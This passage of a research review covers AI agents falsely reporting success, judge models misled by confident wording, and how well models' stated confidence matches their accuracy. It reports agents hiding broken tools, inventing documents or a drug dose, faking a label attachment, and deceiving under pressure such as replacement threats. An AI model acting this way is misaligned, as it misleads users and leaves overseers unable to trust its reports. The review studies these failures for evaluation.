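That figure comes from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are well behind current models. It also depends on which runs Advani left out. Excluding two agent designs that write "success" whenever they finish lowers the rate, while excluding 3,120 runs in which the agent never wrote an entry raises it. The result is useful mainly as a sign that the tau2-bench finding isn't just due to how he classified phrases.

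### Judges swayed by confident wording

Companies often use a second model to read an agent's transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested how well this method detects false success, using five models as judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge evaluated runs from tau2-bench under several sets of instructions, giving a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level for that verdict.

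He used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to score how well the judges separated false successes from real ones. No judge scored above 0.65 under any instructions. Adding a checklist did not help, and showing Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification left it at 0.63.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the highest score of any judge, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's closing message. It scored 0.58 with the message included. Three of the other four judges also did at least slightly better without the message.

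Advani also compared the judges' scores for false successes and honest failures. The agent had failed in both, so a judge that was not swayed by the wording would have scored them about equally, for an AUROC near 0.5. The AUROCs were between 0.18 and 0.30, so the judges usually rated the false successes as more complete. This is partly reasonable, since an agent's admission of failure is good evidence that it failed. But a confident message is weaker evidence of success, and in the false successes it was wrong.

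Much simpler programs did better. They count the words and two-word phrases in a transcript, give less weight to those that are common across transcripts, and learn from labeled examples which ones tend to accompany false success. On tasks outside their training examples, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 to 0.85. A small neural network trained on the same examples did no better.

Advani had identified false successes by their wording, so the programs may only have been detecting the phrases on his list. He checked this by hiding the 30 most important trigger words, which lowered the AUROC by only 0.001. In an easier version of the test, leaving the closing message out of the full transcript lowered the AUROC from 0.932 to 0.924, so the earlier parts of the transcript evidently contain useful signs as well.

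However, the programs learned vocabulary specific to the business they were trained on. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on shop runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, not much above the best judge. The programs were also trained on many labeled examples, whereas the judges were given none. In a small trial, rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases for both the programs and the judges.

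Advani's most striking comparison overstates how much better the word-counting program did than the best judge. He reports that a company reviewing the most suspicious 10% of runs would find 72% of false successes with the program and only 13% with the judge. But his figures imply that about 7% of the program's test runs were false successes, compared with about 46% of the judge's. At that rate, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs would find only about a fifth of the false successes. The AUROC values are the better basis for comparison because they don't depend in this way on how common false successes are.

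The AppWorld result for judges is weaker still. Advani reports that judges separated false successes from honest failures with an AUROC of at most 0.54, against 0.95 for his programs. But he asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was "no" in every case. A judge that always answered correctly, with equal confidence each time, would have scored 0.5.

Good evidence shows that several models from 2024 and 2025 gave too much credit to confident endings when they judged customer-service transcripts. Current models may be better judges, and a judge that can query the database would not have to rely on the agent's wording.

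### Broken tools and missing files

Agents could have completed the OverclaimBench tasks in full, but Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents on tasks that were impossible to complete as requested. For *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, they wrote 200 of these tasks in areas such as medicine, law and economics. The eleven models they tested included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so these results also come from an older generation of models.

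The obstacles were ordinary ones. The averages across the eleven models were as follows:

- When the tool for reading a file was broken, agents gave an answer without mentioning it in 62.5% of cases.
- When the file opened but did not contain the information, they answered as if it did in 76.4%.
- When the right file was unreadable and a similar one lay next to it, they used the substitute without saying so in 53.6%.
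- When the agent had no tool for downloading a document, it failed to report this in 72.0%, and in 22.3% it wrote a fake document itself.
- When the document did not exist online, it failed to report this in 60.7% and faked the document in 45.0%.

Guo and colleagues judged fake documents leniently, counting an agent as honest if its report or the document contained any hint that the contents were made up. GPT-5 often wrote fake documents but labeled them as synthetic, so its dishonesty rate for nonexistent documents was zero.

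In some of these cases, the agent stated a guess as fact. One agent searched for the dose of a blood thinner, and its log recorded "Dose found: None". The agent then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation, and a reader could not have known from the report that the dose was a guess.

Many of the tasks asked for an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to report a problem. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models that had concealed the most, the share of undisclosed failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5 and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. The original rates therefore partly reflect a conflict between the explicit instruction to use a fixed format and the unstated one to report problems, which most users would take for granted.

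Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also lowered the rates in the same three models, from 64–83% to 25–50%. These reductions are substantial for a few sentences of instruction, but a user who had explicitly asked for honesty would still have received a misleading answer at least a quarter of the time.

### Adding pressure

Other tests give the agent a reason to misreport. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from October, adds pressure to everyday tasks from AppWorld. It contains 477 versions of 257 tasks, and an honest response is possible in every version. In some, a message supposedly from an authority tells the agent to do something that conflicts with the user's request. In others, the agent's future use is threatened in a notice, a sponsor wants its product favored, a file or tool is faulty, or the agent runs out of permitted searches.

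One task asked the agent to return a cabinet and forward the email with the return label to a friend. The label attachment was unreadable. One agent said so, while another wrote a text file, gave it the attachment's filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent received the higher score for completing the task, so grading by that score alone would have favored the false report.

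Gemini 3.8 Flash judged every run three times, comparing the agent's reports with what the agent had seen and done up to that point. Among runs with a clear verdict, the share with a deceptive report ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 (0 of 472 runs) to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. "Deceptive" here describes the report, not the agent's intentions. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 1.7%, but it is less certain than the others because about 15% of its runs received no clear verdict.

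Zhang and colleagues also tried sending the message from an authority later in the run. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a deceptive report in all 24 selected tasks when the message came at the start, and in 12 of 23 when it came at the agent's second turn. But some decline was likely even without the delay, because they had selected tasks in which the model had already been deceptive.

Measuring the effect of pressure requires two versions of the same task, one with pressure and one without. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), another October benchmark, reports results for 1,532 such pairs. The versions in each pair share the same facts, files and tools, but one adds a condition that might encourage deception. For example, an editor warns that missing a deadline could lead to the agent's replacement, or a system checks only whether attachments are present and accepts the agent's report for everything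 else.

The added conditions raised the rate of deception for all nine models and in all three kinds of task, by an average of 42 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 2% to 37% in tasks that involve using tools and reporting the results. Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3% to almost 100% in long tasks where new facts arrive along the way. So a low rate under neutral conditions was a poor predictor of how a model would behave under pressure.

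Adding pressure sometimes reduced deception. When Xu and colleagues combined up to four conditions in tests of Claude Opus 5, its deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, while outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. They suggest that a model can recognize a heavy-handed setup as manipulation more easily than a single incentive built into an ordinary task.

A single rate is a poor measure of how often a model deceives, as Claude Opus 5's results show. Under pressure, it gave no deceptive reports in AgentDecept, but its rates in *DECEPEVAL* ranged from 36% to 83%, depending on the kind of task. Even in the neutral version of the long tasks, its rate was 58%. The two benchmarks use different tasks and judging models, and they define deception differently. Zhang and colleagues require a report that materially misleads the user, whereas Xu and colleagues also count misleading actions, including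 ways of exploiting the tests in a coding task.

Anthropic's system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, also suggests that pressure matters. It describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When the model judged the harm to be low, it more often followed instructions from the business deploying it to assert things it knew to be false. But it made fewer false claims of having completed work than its predecessors, so one kind of honesty can improve while the other gets worse.

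### Comparing the designs

Much of the spread in published rates comes from choices that researchers made before any agent started work.

| Test | Obstacle | What counts against the agent | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | None, but a lot to read | Claiming a full review, or not disclosing skipped files | 80% of incomplete runs, 55% of all runs |
| Advani (tau2-bench) | None added | Claiming a completed action in a failed task | 36% of failures, 6% of all runs |
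| Guo and colleagues | Broken tools, missing or unsuitable files | Not disclosing the problem | 54% to 76%, by type of task |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pressure, including faulty tools | False statements, evasive wording or omission of known facts | 0% to 25%, by model |
| Xu and colleagues | Added in half of the runs | Misleading statements or actions | 2% to 58% neutral, 11% to almost 100% under pressure |

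The denominator matters most when interpreting these rates. A rate among failed or incomplete runs measures how an agent reports bad news, while a rate among all runs measures how often a user receives a false report. An agent that rarely fails could misreport many of its failures and still give users few false reports.

Claude Fable 5's results differ widely between two tests. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's system card, cites the developer's own test of how honestly models summarize code. Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 gave misleading reports in 40 of 100 runs, and in 40 of the 53 where it had skipped files. These results are compatible because the tests involve different work and the last figure includes only runs in which the agent had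 an omission to disclose, but neither result can substitute for the other.

Deliberately breaking a tool makes a test efficient because every run then contains a problem to disclose, but the results don't show how often tools break in ordinary use. OverclaimBench is closer to normal work, although its tasks were chosen to be long enough that agents would skip files.

How a test defines omissions can also affect its results. About a third of the misleading reports in OverclaimBench were omissions, while in AgentDecept, 83% of the deceptive reports that the judge could classify were explicit false statements. Part of the reason may be that AgentDecept required evidence that the agent already knew the fact it left out, while OverclaimBench required only that the agent had skipped files and not disclosed it.

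All of these tests look mainly for reports that conflict with the record, which is only one of the three ways to overstate certainty. Some of Guo and colleagues' impossible tasks also detect guesses stated as fact. The tests mostly miss reports that leave out the conditions a claim depends on.

The agent in the prediction-market example would pass nearly all of these tests. No tool failed, it reported its purchases accurately, and a program that compared its report with the accounts would find two matching orders.

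## Experiments on whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Comparing the prediction-market agent's report with its transcript would not expose the problem, because nothing in the transcript contradicts the word "risk-free". In experiments on confidence, researchers instead collect many statements, record how sure a model was of each, and count how many turned out to be true. An agent that called every trade certain would score badly once enough of them had failed.

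In most of these experiments, researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase. Confidence stated on request may differ from the assurances that agents put in their reports unprompted.

### Agents' estimates of their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether agents can predict their own success. They randomly chose 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines across four files. An agent attempted each task, and automatic tests determined whether it succeeded. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success.

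The estimating agents could read the code but not run or change it. Some saw only the task, before any work had started. Others looked at work in progress or reviewed the finished changes (the patch). In one version of the review, the agent was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |
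| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a bug hunt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Discrimination before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discrimination after an ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination after a bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of the tasks. Its average estimate of its chance of success was 99% before it started work, which is close to a guarantee, and 77% when it reviewed the patches. It gave nearly every task the same estimate, so a user could not have used the estimates to decide which patches to check.

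An agent that answered "50%" every time would have had a Brier score of 0.25. All nine combinations of model and method in the table scored worse, from 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.5's bug hunts to 0.77 for Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before the work. The errors were mostly overconfident. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

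Any bias models have toward their own work does not explain the result. In a smaller comparison on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. The estimates were too high in every pairing.

The ban on running code matters more. Reading a patch can verify some assumptions, such as whether a function returns a required field, but it can't replace running the program, as the failed revenue workflow showed. Agents that can run their own tests may give better estimates than the agents in this study did. The models are also about a year old, and the study covers only programming.

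### Why earlier estimates may discriminate better

In all three models, estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than estimates from an ordinary review, even though the reviewing agent could see the finished work.

The evidence for this difference is weak. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, so the two mostly overlap. The difference is not statistically significant for any single model. Kaddour and colleagues call the agreement between the three models suggestive, but if there were no real difference, the earlier estimate would still do better in all three of three independent comparisons one time in eight. These comparisons were also not independent, because all three models attempted the same tasks.

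Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention away from what made the task hard. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the work, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and said the biggest risk was having to name a setting exactly without a reference to check. After the work, the reviewing agent gave 82% and wrote that the "logic seems sound". The quoted part of its explanation does not mention the setting's name, and the patch failed.

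If this is typical, reviewing finished work can cause an agent to drop a condition it identified earlier. One example can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to keep the risks an agent lists at the start and check each one at the end.

Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The drop did not help identify failing runs, because confidence fell slightly more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points). When the same model reviewed the finished patches, its average estimate was 61%. The instructions also differed, and those for work in progress told the agent to consider signs of confusion. An agent's stated confidence evidently depends a great deal on what it is looking at and how it is asked.

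### What a bug hunt changes

Asking for bugs lowered the average estimates by about 14 points. To measure the effect on calibration, Kaddour and colleagues used the expected calibration error. This involves sorting the estimates into bands by stated confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the actual success rate in each band, and averaging the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in band b − average confidence in band b|,

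where n_b is the number of estimates in band b and N is the total. Zero is perfect. The bug hunt reduced the error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5.

When a model is overconfident, lowering all its estimates improves calibration even if it has found nothing wrong. This seems to be what happened with GPT-5.2-Codex, whose estimates fell by 11 points for successful patches and 12 points for failed ones. A standard statistical correction, which uses known outcomes to convert stated confidence into a realistic probability, reduced the model's calibration error to 0.01 without searching for bugs.

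The other two models may have found real faults when they hunted for bugs. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failed patches and 5 for successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, though neither difference was statistically significant. In one task, a library catalog had to start showing a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw that the patch added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch, assumed this was enough, and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug hunter also read the function that prepares the output, found that it would leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

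A bug hunt cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review. Even after the bug hunt, the average estimates were 20 to 40 points too high.

### From quiz answers to reasoning models

Researchers began asking language models about their confidence before agents were in wide use. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) credits a 2022 paper by Lin, Hilton and Evans with introducing verbalized confidence. Also in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Kaddour and colleagues adapted that idea, replacing the probability that a model knows an answer with the probability that an agent will complete a task.

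Later work was less encouraging. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment led by Trent Cash, then at Carnegie Mellon University, in which people and four chatbots estimated their scores on tasks such as identifying sketches, both before and after doing them. Both groups were too optimistic at first. People typically lowered their estimates after the task, but the chatbots tended not to. Gemini expected to identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14. Those chatbots are now old, and Gemini was unusually bad at the task. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 sketches.

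Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can still state high confidence in wrong answers. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three small reasoning models answer each of a set of mathematics questions ten times and state their confidence. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%. Most of the rest gave one of a few high values, whether the answer was right or wrong.

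This pattern largely persisted after one of the models was trained with rewards for calibration. That model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues tested only small models, but Gemini 3 Pro's average confidence of 99% suggests that larger ones can have the same problem.

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence without asking for it, for example by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that need only a model's output and found that none was best across their four models and four question sets. They also caution that stated confidence may reflect a learned communication style more than how much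 the model knows.

Agreement is weak evidence when every answer relies on the same unchecked assumption. If ten runs of the prediction-market agent all assumed that the two contracts had identical rules, they would all agree that the profit was certain. Kaddour and colleagues found a similar problem across three models. In 87% of cases, all three made the same prediction before work began about whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

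### How often models guess when they do not know

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess incorrectly instead of declining to answer when they do not know the answer. This hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer.

Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. It reported that two other leading models guessed far more often, with rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The comparison is not exact because the firm ran these two at maximum effort and the Gemini models at high effort, and the effort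 setting controls how much computation a model spends on an answer.

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 24 wrongly, and declines 16. Its hallucination rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%, although only 29% of the answers it gave were wrong. A more cautious model answers 20 correctly and 4 wrongly, and declines 76. Its rate is 5%, although 17% of its answers were wrong and it answered only a third as many questions correctly as the first model.

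Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, which goes up for correct answers, goes down for wrong ones and does not change for refusals. On this measure, the first invented model would lead by 36 to 16. When it introduced the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

The rate is relevant to guesses stated as fact, but it depends on whether a model answers, not on how strongly it words the answer, so "it may have been 1974" and "it was certainly 1974" both count as guesses. The test also covers only what models can recall, while an agent can often look a fact up. A model that guesses readily from memory may still check when it has a search tool, which the test doesn't measure.

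### Turning phrases into probabilities

Most people express confidence in words, so researchers who compare that confidence with accuracy have to decide what probability each phrase stands for. They have used several methods.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined psychological studies going back to 1967 into a table of the probabilities people assign to 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. People put "certain" at 96%, "very likely" at 85% and "likely" at 66%. "Absolutely certain" came out at 92%, lower than "certain", probably because the two figures come from different studies with different scales.

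These values are relevant to whether an assurance should count as a claim of 100%. People seem to leave some room for doubt even in the strongest phrases. But nobody can rate a phrase above 100%, so a few low ratings are enough to pull the average below it. The table doesn't include "guaranteed" or "risk-free".

Another method measures how often a model is right when it uses a phrase, rather than what people understand the phrase to mean. Duan and colleagues instructed models to include phrases from their list in answers to quiz questions. They then searched for the set of phrase values that best predicted which answers were correct. If an answer contained several phrases, they averaged the values. Because some phrases were rare, they also adjusted the fit to favor similar values for similarly worded phrases. The table compares the results for GPT-4o on science questions with people's ratings.

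| Phrase | People's rating | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Sure | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Some values in the table probably come from fitting many phrases to a few hundred questions, and they are not success rates. If they were, GPT-4o would have been more reliable when it wrote "I think" than when it wrote "very likely", and always wrong when it wrote "likely", which is hard to believe. The word "because" received exactly the same value as "very likely", although it expresses no confidence. For the older GPT-3.5-Turbo on medical questions, "likely" had a value of 0.997 and "highly likely" had 0.008.

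The broader conclusion that people's ratings fit models poorly has better support. On a set of school mathematics problems, people's ratings separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than chance. With the fitted values, the AUROC rose to about 0.6 on questions that Duan and colleagues had not used for fitting. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo are old, and a model that has to choose from a list may use phrases it would otherwise avoid.

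Liu and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of correct answers among those containing a given phrase. They asked seven models to add one expression of confidence to each answer and repeated this on seven sets of questions. A phrase's success rate on one set predicted accuracy on new questions from that set with an average calibration error of about 8%. For questions from a different set, the error rose to about 18%. The phrases' ranking by accuracy also changed between sets, so one phrase could signal more reliable answers than another in law but less reliable ones in medicine.

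The models' stated numbers had an average error of about 17%. Liu and colleagues converted the phrases using known results but left the numbers as they were, so the comparison doesn't fairly show that phrases are better than numbers within a question set. Stronger models used phrases more consistently across question sets, so newer models may do better than the ones tested.

In all these studies, a model could misjudge its chances or describe them badly, and the results don't separate the two faults. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) isolated errors of description by giving nine models the probabilities. Each model received 100 simulated predictions of an event, such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis, and had to pick one of seven phrases for its likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". It also had to describe how uncertain the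 prediction was.

The models usually picked the same phrase when they got the same input again, but they did not reliably choose phrases expressing higher probability for more probable events. A model might describe one event as "likely" and a more probable one as "unlikely". Descriptions of uncertainty were worse, and the setting alone could change the choice of phrase. Giving the models the summary figures instead of having them work these out made them less sensitive to the setting but did not fix the calibration. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in putting probabilities into words. Most of the models tested were small, although the tests included GPT-5.4, and the scoring also penalized models for never using some of the phrases.

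If that conclusion is right, an agent could have a reasonable estimate of its chances and still describe it in the wrong words. The experiment included no probability above 95%, so it does not show whether models reserve their strongest phrase for cases closer to certain.

### Words, numbers and internal signals in seven languages

A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, so researchers can measure its confidence without the model stating it. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared this measure with what models write in English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi.

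Terranova and colleagues first asked native speakers how confident an AI model appeared to be in 80 answers per language. Each person gave a range instead of a single figure, and these ranges were on average between 22 and 29 percentage points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most doubtful answers than others did, while Japanese speakers read less into the most confident ones. The researchers therefore represented each phrase as a spread of probabilities.

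They then gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language to 23 versions of publicly available models and measured confidence in four ways:

- the internal probability of the letter that the model chose;
- the share of ten repeated answers that agreed;
- a phrase in the answer, which they converted using the speakers' ratings;
- a percentage that the model stated.

The internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated answers, phrases, and stated percentages. Models tended to state multiples of five, and some gave less than 25% for questions with four options, where a random guess has a 25% chance of being right. Calibration was best in English, and the difference was significant for every other language except French. The gap remained after Terranova and colleagues accounted for differences in accuracy.

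These results suggest that models lose information when they express confidence. Even the internal signal's average calibration error rose from 0.11 to 0.28 when the model also had to write a phrase.

When the models answered in their own words, phrases were better calibrated than internal probabilities, but both were poor, with calibration errors of 0.49 and 0.54. An internal probability partly reflects how natural the text is, which matters less when the model has only four letters to choose from. An agent's report is much closer to a free-form answer. Internal probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models. The largest model in this study was a small fraction of the size of the leading ones.

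### How rarely earlier models hedged

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, give the fullest account of how models used confident and doubtful phrases. In the second half of 2023, they put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, using 49 prompts, which produced 125,244 answers. They read samples of the answers to identify 76 expressions of certainty and 105 of doubt, then counted these automatically.

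When the question didn't mention confidence, only 5% of the answers expressed any level of it. Asking the models to explain their reasoning raised the figure to 16%, and asking about certainty raised it to 65%. The models could therefore hedge, but they rarely did so unless asked. Readers may also treat an answer without a hedge as a confident one, since those in the same study relied on plain statements about as often as on confident ones.

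Across all prompts except the plain question, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. These phrases gave some information about accuracy, since confident answers were wrong 47% of the time and doubtful ones 68% of the time. A random guess would have been wrong 75% of the time.

The 47% probably overstates how unreliable the models were when they sounded confident without being told to. Some of the prompts told them to explain their reasoning "using expressions of certainty", and a model that followed this instruction would have sounded certain whether or not it had good grounds for its answer. Zhou and colleagues balanced these with prompts that asked for uncertainty, which makes the comparison between certainty and doubt fairer, but the 47% still includes answers to the prompts that asked for certainty.

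Confident phrases appeared in only 17% of the wrong answers. Most of these answers were plain statements or used milder wording, so a filter for words such as "certain" would have missed them.

Zhou and colleagues then looked into why chatbots hedge so little. Developers train chatbots partly on the judgments of human raters, who pick the better of two answers. In four public collections of such comparisons, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters picked hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones.

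The raters also picked plain texts 9% more often than confident ones, so they did not favor strong assurances. A scoring model trained on these collections showed the same order more clearly, with average scores of 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for confident ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. These preferences help explain why models omit hedges, but not why an agent would add "guaranteed". The collections show only which texts raters preferred, not why, so hedged texts may have been worse in other ways.

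### Counts of the strongest words

No published study appears to have counted words such as "guaranteed", "certainly" or "no risk" in agents' reports and checked each claim against what happened. Several studies of quiz answers have done something similar.

Zhou and colleagues counted 2,215 uses of "absolutely certain", 731 of "completely certain" and 650 of "definitely". But they give accuracy only for all expressions of certainty combined, so their results don't show whether "absolutely certain" was more reliable than "I'm confident". "Guaranteed" is not among the 20 most common confident phrases. Of the 106 common expressions they selected to show to readers, only "I can't guarantee" and "I cannot guarantee" contain "guarantee". Any automatic count of the word would have to separate such denials from promises.

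Duan and colleagues fitted a value of 1.00 to "absolutely certain", which is weak evidence that GPT-4o used the phrase only for correct answers, because the same procedure put "likely" at zero. Gemini 3 Pro's results point the other way, since it gave 99% estimates for tasks that it mostly failed.

Measuring how often claims made with the strongest words come true would take a lot of data, because those words leave so little room for error. Suppose researchers collected 300 independent claims labeled "guaranteed" and every one came true. If the real failure rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the researchers could be reasonably confident that fewer than about 1% of such claims fail, but not that none do. Zhou and colleagues had more than enough examples of "absolutely certain" to estimate its accuracy this way. For agents, researchers would also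 have to find out whether each predicted outcome occurred, which may take months for a trade or a construction plan.

### Why good calibration on quizzes may not carry over to plans

A model that was perfectly calibrated on quiz questions could still be badly overconfident about a plan. Calibration is an average, so it can hide large differences between groups of statements.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements with 95% confidence and 950 are true, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level. Suppose also that it had checked 900 of the statements, of which 891 (99%) are true, but only 59 of the 100 it had not checked are true. If a plan depends on five independent assumptions from the unchecked group, the chance that all five hold is 0.59⁵, or about 7%. Someone who relied on the model's overall calibration would have calculated 0.95⁵, or about 77%. These numbers are invented, but the definition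 of calibration allows them.

Changing the subject matter is also a problem. Liu and colleagues found that the average error for phrases more than doubled when they moved from one set of quiz questions to another. The error might grow even more when moving from quiz questions to plans, since these differ more than two quizzes do, but none of these studies measured this.

A quiz also specifies what the model has to judge, whereas an agent making a plan first has to notice that it is making an assumption. If asked whether the two contracts used the same weather station, the prediction-market agent could have given a well-calibrated answer, such as 70%. But if it never considered the question while planning, that doubt could not affect its confidence in the profit.

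Stated confidence is harder to score on plans than on quiz questions with an answer key, because a plan can succeed for a while even though one of its assumptions is false. If an agent calls prediction-market trades "risk-free" when each has a 4% chance of failing, 12 independent trades still have about a 61% chance of all succeeding. If they did, a researcher who scored only those 12 would conclude that "risk-free" had been perfectly calibrated.

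## Experiments on how people respond to confident wording

The harm from an unjustified assurance depends on how the reader responds to it. A user who ignores the words "risk-free" and reads both markets' rules, for example, loses nothing. Researchers have studied these responses by showing people similar content in more or less confident wording. Most of the experiments use answers to questions rather than agents' reports. The confident versions use phrases such as "I am sure", "undoubtedly" or "definitely", and none of the experiments tests the word "guaranteed" on its own.

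### Trust, reliance and correct reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people whether a system seems competent or whether they would want to use it. Reliance is behavior, such as submitting the AI's answer as one's own. Correct reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

Wording can make readers rely less on an AI's answers without making their decisions to accept or reject those answers any more correct. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 50 of them right, and a reader accepts or rejects each one. The numbers in the table are invented.

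| Wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80 | 50 |
| A hedge on every answer | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60 | 50 |
| A hedge on the wrong answers only | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60 | 70 |

Hedging every answer cuts reliance by a quarter but does not help readers make more correct decisions. An experiment that measured only reliance could not distinguish hedging every answer from hedging only the wrong ones.

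The effect of hedging also depends on how accurate the AI is. If 80 of the 100 answers were right and the reader behaved the same way, hedging every answer would lower the number of correct decisions from 68 to 56. If only 20 were right, hedging every answer would raise the number from 32 to 44. Experiments with a very inaccurate AI therefore tend to make hedging look helpful.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

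Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. One group had no AI. The others saw responses from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of these groups, a randomly chosen half of the responses began with a hedge, either personal ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

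| | No hedges | Personal hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

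Compared with people who saw no hedges, those who saw personal hedges agreed with the AI less often and answered correctly more often, and both differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant. Almost all of the improvement in accuracy came from questions the AI got wrong, although Kim and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

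Random hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong, but they probably helped because people could look things up and the hedges prompted some of them to do so. In the group with personal hedges, people reported using their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

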